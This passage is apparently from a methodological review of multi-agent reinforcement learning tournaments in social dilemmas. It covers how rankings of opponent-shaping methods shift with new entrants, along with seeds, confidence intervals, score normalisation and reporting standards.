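Lee and colleagues added Shaper to Chicken and the Stag Hunt after they had computed the first scores. In their version of Chicken, both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Shaper's arrival rearranged the ranking:

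| Method | Score without Shaper | Score with Shaper | Payoff against Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.81 (1st) | 1.52 (3rd) | 0.07 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 1.78 (2nd) | 1.49 (4th) | 0.06 |
| Reciprocator | 1.70 (3rd) | 1.56 (1st) | 0.82 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 (4th) | 1.53 (2nd) | 0.98 |
| POLA, fitted model | 1.60 (5th) | 1.34 (6th) | 0.03 |
| M-FOS | 1.60 (6th) | 1.34 (7th) | 0.06 |
| Shaper | – | 1.35 (5th) | – |

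The other six methods played one another exactly as before. The ranking changed because Shaper drove straight, and the methods that usually swerved collected nearly 1 point per round against it, while those that didn't got almost nothing. The top three scores differ by only 0.04, so the new order is fragile too. Lee and colleagues deserve credit for publishing this change, since it moved their own method out of first place.

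This ranking lacks a property that social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes. Under a voting rule with this property, the order of A and B depends only on how voters compare A with B. When methods are ranked by their average score across partners, a third method, C, can change the order of A and B, because both are scored partly on how they do with C.

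In the prisoner's dilemma too, much of the reward that separated these methods came from one easy partner, the naive learner. If one removes it and averages the remaining pairings, DUOS stays first, but its average falls from 2.18 to 1.93. Reciprocator rises from seventh to third, tied with Shaper at 1.72, and M-FOS drops from fourth to fifth.

This problem is older than opponent shaping. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat won. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) restored the surviving programs, and tit-for-tat won again. The paper then added many more strategies and found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to beat as long as the original entries were in the majority.

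**A higher score can also come with a lower rank.** DUOS played Chicken using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee and colleagues also trained a rule on Chicken itself and entered it in place of the transferred one, in the field without Shaper:

| | Transferred rule | Rule trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Tournament score** | 1.810 | 2.105 |
| **Rank among six** | 1st | 3rd |
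| **DUOS's payoff against M-FOS** | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| **M-FOS's payoff against DUOS** | 0.30 | 3.87 |
| **Exploitability** | 0.020 | 0.885 |

The trained rule swerves when its partner doesn't, so it gets about 1 point instead of crashing. M-FOS gains far more from this, and its average rises from 1.60 to 2.31, above DUOS's. The trained rule is the better choice for an owner who wants points from this field, even though it ranks lower. An owner worried about partners designed to exploit the agent might prefer the transferred rule.

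### What the separate self-play scores add

Lee and colleagues excluded self-play from the main scores and ranked it separately. DUOS also came first in self-play, with a mean of 0.971 over four games, ahead of Reciprocator at 0.595. The mean leaves out matching pennies, because two copies of the same method always average zero in that game. A version of M-FOS trained partly against other M-FOS learners did slightly better than DUOS in the prisoner's dilemma, but it wasn't a tournament entrant.

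Putting the two sets of results together gives a version of the adoption test, in which one of two DUOS owners switches to another method:

| Game | Payoff if both use DUOS | Best payoff from switching | Method that earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.93 | 2.76 | LOLA, fitted model |
| Chicken, transferred rule | 2.92 | 2.54 | LOLA, fitted model |
| Stag Hunt, transferred rule | 3.79 | 3.57 | M-FOS or POLA |
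| Coin Game | 0.014 | 0.127 | Shaper |

In the three matrix games, no owner would gain by switching from DUOS to another method in the tournament. In Coin Game, where DUOS is in effect a naive learner, an owner would gain by switching to Shaper or M-FOS. An owner would also gain by switching from the rule trained on Chicken, because two copies of it earn 2.90 each and a switch to M-FOS brings 3.87. These comparisons cover only the methods in the tournament, so an owner might still gain by switching to a method outside it.

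### The only reward-based entrant

Reciprocator was the only entrant that changes an agent's training reward. It placed first in Chicken, seventh of nine in the prisoner's dilemma, and last in the Stag Hunt and Coin Game. Among Reciprocator, M-FOS, LOLA and a naive learner, Reciprocator had the second-highest average in Zhou and colleagues' own round robin for the prisoner's dilemma, but the lowest in the 2026 tournament.

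The two studies differ most clearly when Reciprocator plays the naive learner. In the 2024 experiment, Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and the naive learner −1.06, where full cooperation gives −1 each. In the tournament, they averaged 1.08 and 1.93, where full cooperation gives 3 each. Reciprocator therefore established little cooperation under tournament conditions, even though it passed its reproduction check.

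Several settings could be responsible. In the earlier experiment, agents followed exact gradients, while the tournament's Reciprocator learned from sampled practice matches and had only 50 matches to influence its partner. The payoffs also differed. The published formula for Reciprocator's bonus multiplies two effects on returns, so doubling all payoffs quadruples the bonus. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the bonus's weight by hand, and the tournament used a weight of 5 in every matrix game. Testing several weights would show whether this one was responsible.

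Reciprocator was the only reward-shaping entrant, and it can't represent the whole approach. It is also an unusual example because its bonus is meant to influence what the partner learns. The tournament had no agents with inequity aversion, social value orientation or a simple prosocial weight. Adding naive learners trained on partly shared rewards, at several weights, would take little extra computation. They would probably do badly against M-FOS and Shaper, which trained to exploit naive learners, but they would change the scores of every method they played against.

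## How should the results be reported?

A tournament ranking reduces each method's results to one number. Researchers usually want to claim something more specific, such as that a method resists exploitation, but an exploitable method can still rank first. It is safer to decide on the claims in advance and give each one its own table.

### Four claims and the results they need

| Claim | Result that supports it | Result that doesn't |
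|---|---|---|
| It raises welfare if everyone adopts it | Every agent's original payoff in groups that all use the method, compared with groups of naive learners | A high score against other methods |
| It pays the agent that adopts it | The adopter's gain when it switches and the others don't | A high self-play score |
| It works without privileged information | Scores after removing each privileged input | A high score with full access |
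| It resists exploitation | The payoff of an exploiter trained against it, minus that of a reference strategy | A high average against partners that never trained to exploit it |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates supports the first claim and fails the second and fourth.

The evidence for the fourth claim depends on how strong the exploiter is. For their final measurements, Lee and colleagues trained each exploiter for 300 iterations, twice as long as the exploiters DUOS had trained against, and let it read DUOS's current policy. Both choices make a low exploitability figure more convincing. A paper should therefore state the exploiter's training budget and its access to the policy being tested.

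### When is a single ranking defensible?

A single ranking makes sense when its readers share one purpose. The company with the robot fleet, for example, can rank methods by total original payoff in groups that all use the same method, at a fixed budget. Even when readers' purposes differ, a method that does at least as well as every other on every measure ranks first, however readers weight the measures.

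Without a shared purpose, the measures may not combine into any ranking. Suppose three methods place as follows:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare if everyone adopts it | A | B | C |
| Gain to a lone adopter | B | C | A |
| Resistance to exploitation | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote among the measures produces a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found such a cycle among real language models scored on three metrics. Adding up ranks avoids cycles, but a new entrant can then reorder the others, as Shaper did in Chicken. In one of the examples in *Beyond Arrow*, adding Llama-2 changed the order of models near the top. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), the top place is still clear when exactly one model ranks at least as high as each rival on at least half the tasks.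 None of A, B and C meets that condition.

The results are then best reported as a set of trade-offs. A paper can drop any method if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, then describe what each remaining method gives up. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored language models' actions, written reasoning and messages separately in 24 games. Models built for reasoning scored well on reasoning but often poorly on messages, which a single combined score would have hidden.

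A defensible ranking may contain ties. In one setting with three agents and six tasks, Cardei and colleagues found that the best of nine algorithms scored 0.505 and five others scored between 0.497 and 0.503. With five seeds per algorithm, none of those five differed significantly from the best, and the results table marks them accordingly. Numbering the six from first to sixth would have suggested differences that the data can't support, though the lack of significant differences doesn't prove that they are equally good.

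### Seeds, intervals and paired differences

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the agents' initial policies and the chance events in training, so each new seed gives a new training run. The run is the unit of replication, because ten thousand test episodes with one trained pair measure that pair precisely but reveal little about what another run would produce. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore repeats each experiment 25 times and counts each repetition's average as one result. Two agents that trained together also count as one result, since each learned in response to the other.

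A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true average in 95% of experiments. One common procedure, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the observed seeds, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score each time. The middle 95% of those scores form the interval.

With few seeds, the bootstrap interval can be badly wrong. If 60% of a method's runs end in cooperation, there is a 22% chance that all three runs in a three-seed experiment will. The interval will then be very narrow and will miss the true average. Similarly, on two of the eight tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three runs happened to give similar results, and the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three.

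Researchers disagree about how many seeds are enough. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of reinforcement-learning benchmarks, concludes that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. The *CRAX* experiments suggest that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks, and the benchmark uses ten. The *CRAX* advice concerns the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true value, and it suits tasks where runs differ only slightly. Social dilemmas can need many more seeds. For example, an experimenter needs about 80 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that cooperates in 60% of runs and one that cooperates in 80%.

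In a tournament, one training run affects every pairing its agent plays. Lee and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole training seeds 2,000 times and recomputing every score and rank each time. The interval was 0.78 to 0.85 for DUOS's mean and 0.64 to 0.78 for Shaper's. With only three to five seeds per trained method, the true uncertainty may be larger. The intervals were also computed for a fixed list of entrants, so they don't cover the chance that different entrants would have changed the ranking.

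**Paired differences** can make better use of a few seeds. If methods A and B each run once from every starting point, the experimenter can subtract B's score from A's within each pair. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

so pairing helps if the same starting points tend to be good or bad for both methods. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference over ten seeds falls from 0.22 to 0.10.

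Lee and colleagues measured what DUOS gained from training against exploiters by pairing each seed's rule from before that stage with its rule from after it. In matching pennies, exploitability fell by 0.232, with an interval of 0.171 to 0.292. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fell by 0.029, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.114 to a rise of 0.057, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra training helped there. Pairing suits this comparison because each later rule developed from the earlier one. Giving two unrelated algorithms the same seed number may not help, because once their agents act differently, the same random numbers control different events.

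### When some seeds cooperate and others defect

Suppose that ten pairs of agents train in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one pair per seed. These are the invented average payoffs per agent:

1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0

The mean score is 2.18, with a usual 95% interval of 1.48 to 2.88, but no pair scored within that interval. Six pairs learned to cooperate and four learned to defect, so the mean is not typical of either group.

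Another method might give ten pairs that all average 2.2. The two means are almost the same, but the methods would suit different users. Someone who can train ten pairs and keep the best would do better with the first method, which usually produces a pair that cooperates almost fully. Someone who can train only once would run a 40% risk of near-total defection with that method, if the ten seeds are representative.

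The clearest summary is the share of seeds that reach cooperation, here six out of ten. The exact 95% interval is 26% to 88%, so ten seeds leave the true rate very uncertain. The experimenter has to define cooperation before seeing the results. A threshold of 2.7 on the pair's average reward would work here, because the average is only 2.5 when one agent exploits the other.

**Hartigan's dip test** checks whether results form more than one cluster. It compares the curve showing what share of seeds scored at or below each value with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the distribution had only one peak. For the ten seeds above, the dip is about 0.19 and the p-value is below 0.01, so a single peak is a poor explanation.

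The dip test can miss a serious problem. When seeds form two tight clusters, the dip is about half the share of seeds in the smaller cluster. If only two of the ten pairs had defected, the dip would have been about 0.1, which isn't significant, even though a 20% failure rate could matter a great deal to an owner. Reports should therefore include the share of cooperating seeds whatever the test finds.

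Pant and Yu consider ten seeds enough for the dip test and 16 comfortably enough. They ran it before making any claim about clusters, which is a good rule. In one game, the returns of three related algorithms each appeared to form two clusters. With 16 runs per algorithm, the p-values were 0.0036, 0.0050 and 0.349, so they claimed two clusters for only the first two. But they had pooled runs with different training rewards, which could create clusters even if every seed behaved alike. They also described the third algorithm's returns as having a single peak, which a non-significant result can't establish.

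The same method can learn to cooperate with some seeds and fail with others. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), one LOLA run learned to cooperate, but four others that differed only in their seeds failed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes five runs in which a planning agent rewarded and punished two learners in Coin Game. Some runs produced only slight cooperation, and one learner could earn much more than the other, so a paper should also give each agent's payoff for every seed.

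### How a new entrant changes the averages

To average results over several games, researchers first have to put them on one scale. Min–max normalisation is the rescaling from the 2026 tournament:

(score − worst entrant's score) / (best entrant's score − worst entrant's score)

The scale then depends on who enters. In this invented example, each method plays only copies of itself, so a new entrant can't affect how the others play. In both games, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and the best joint welfare gives each agent 3. Method D enters last:

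| Method | Game 1 payoff | Game 2 payoff | Min–max average before D | Min–max average after D | Average on a fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Naive learner | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | 3.0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B leads before D arrives and A leads afterwards, although neither has changed. D raised the top score in game 2 from 2 to 3, which halved the value of B's advantage there. The fixed scale replaces the worst and best entrants with mutual defection and best joint welfare:

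(score − mutual defection) / (best joint welfare per agent − mutual defection)

On this scale, A leads B by the same amount with or without D. The averages after adding D match the fixed-scale averages only because the entrants' scores then happen to span the full range from 1 to 3.

In the 2026 tournament, the naive learner's five-game mean rose from 0.249 to 0.391 when Shaper was added to the games of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Fixed reference points would have removed only part of that change, because Shaper was also a new partner for every other method. An experimenter also has to fix the list of partners to remove the rest.

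A fixed scale suits group averages better than single agents' payoffs, because an exploiter that earns 5 in the prisoner's dilemma scores 2 on a scale that should end at 1. In a grid game, the best joint welfare may be unknown. Researchers can use the best published value instead, but they have to name it. If a better value appears later, they have to keep the original scale unchanged or publish the new one as a separate version. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by giving scores as a percentage of the maximum reward, which is known for its games.

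### A protocol from cooperative research

Researchers who study teams with a shared reward ran into many of these problems earlier. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) examined 75 papers published since 2016. A third gave no measure of uncertainty, and about 40% of those from 2021 had no ablation study, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Published scores for QMIX, a popular algorithm, differed widely on the same StarCraft map, even between papers that used the same game version and training time.

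The choice of maps could also decide a comparison. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data from 14 maps on which QMIX had outperformed another algorithm, VDN. When they kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

They proposed a standard protocol with these defaults:

- ten training runs per algorithm, each lasting 2 million steps
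- 32 test episodes after every 10,000 steps, with averages and 95% intervals
- a final test of 320 episodes, using the best joint policy found during training
- min–max scores, combined across tasks with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results
- equal computing budgets for tuning each baseline, and publication of all settings, code and raw results

**Evidence of adoption is mixed.** *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with the protocol's, checked 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers that reported no measure of spread had barely changed, from 33.8% to 31%. The share that stated how many test runs they used fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. But the protocol came out in September 2022, too late to influence most of these papers, so the audit is weak evidence about whether the protocol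 worked.

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) says that researchers whose agents learn through live play have adopted the protocol. Among papers on learning from recorded data, it found that five seeds were most common, that no StarCraft scenario appeared in every paper, and that many claimed improvements weren't statistically significant. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports 75% intervals, which make results look more certain because they are about 60% as wide as the protocol's 95% intervals. Cardei and colleagues used 95% intervals in 2026, but with five seeds. Reporting intervals seems to have become more common than running the ten seeds that would make them more reliable.

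**Parts of the protocol fail when agents' interests differ.** Gorsane and colleagues designed it for teams and acknowledge that limit. The protocol records one return per team, which hides how the agents divide the total. It also doesn't specify which partners to test with, because a team normally trains and works together.

"The best joint policy found during training" is also ambiguous, since the best policy for one agent may be the worst for another. Choosing the policy with the highest total reward can still mislead, because cooperation can be temporary. In one of the failed LOLA runs described above, the agents partly cooperated for a while and then stopped. Testing that run at its best point could count it as a success, so agents that may keep learning need to be tested at the end of training or later.

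The interquartile mean can hide defection because it discards the lowest quarter of the results. If eight pairs in ten cooperate fully and two defect, the score is the same as for perfect cooperation. Discarding low results is useful in a team game, where it removes the occasional crash, but in a social dilemma those runs may be the ones that matter. Min–max scores have the weakness shown earlier. The advice on the number of runs, equal tuning, ablations and raw data applies to social dilemmas without change.

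### A reporting form

Failed runs are easily left out of reported results. *Rollout Cards* (Masters and Liu, 2026) checked 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents and found that none reported how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped alongside the main scores. It proposes publishing the full record of each run, the rules for turning it into a score and a list of everything left out. Pant and Yu mark runs that produced undefined values differently from runs that would have taken too long, and leave both out of the averages. A paper that excludes runs from its averages should also report how many it excluded.

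The form below covers one entrant of each kind in the prisoner's dilemma of the 2026 tournament. Payoffs are per round:

| | Reciprocator (reward shaping) | Shaper (learning-aware) |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Own payoff plus a bonus for responding in kind | Own payoff over a whole lifetime |
| **Access during the test** | Partner's latest policy and payoffs | Moves seen in play |
| **Training before the test** | None | 10 million lifetimes (10 billion rounds) |
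| **Rounds per tested lifetime** | 1,000 scored, about 2 million practice | 1,000 scored |
| **Settings** | Authors' released code | Authors' configuration files |
| **Training seeds** | None, because it learns during the test | 3 |
| **Partners** | Eight other methods | Eight other methods |
| **Own average payoff** | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| **Partners' average payoff** | 2.39 | 1.61 |
| **Joint welfare, fixed scale** | 0.51 | 0.39 |
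| **With a naive learner (own payoff, partner's)** | 1.08, 1.93 | 3.53, 1.57 |
| **Self-play, min–max scale** | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| **Exploitability** | Not measured | Not measured |
| **Reproduction** | Published formula failed on 8 of 8 seeds, released code passed on 8 of 8 | Failed: average of 2.97 against a target of 3.15, with 1 of 3 seeds passing |

Shaper earned more for itself, while pairs that included Reciprocator earned more in total. The higher total is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because one player exploiting the other gives a total of 5, not far below the 6 from mutual cooperation. Reciprocator's partners earned much more than it did, so part of the higher total may come from Reciprocator being exploited.

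Only Shaper has evidence here for working without privileged information, and it first needed 10 billion rounds of simulated practice. The self-play scores favour Reciprocator, but Lee and colleagues' table reports them only on the min–max scale, so the form can't show how close two agents using either method came to full cooperation. Neither method has results to support a claim that it resists exploitation.
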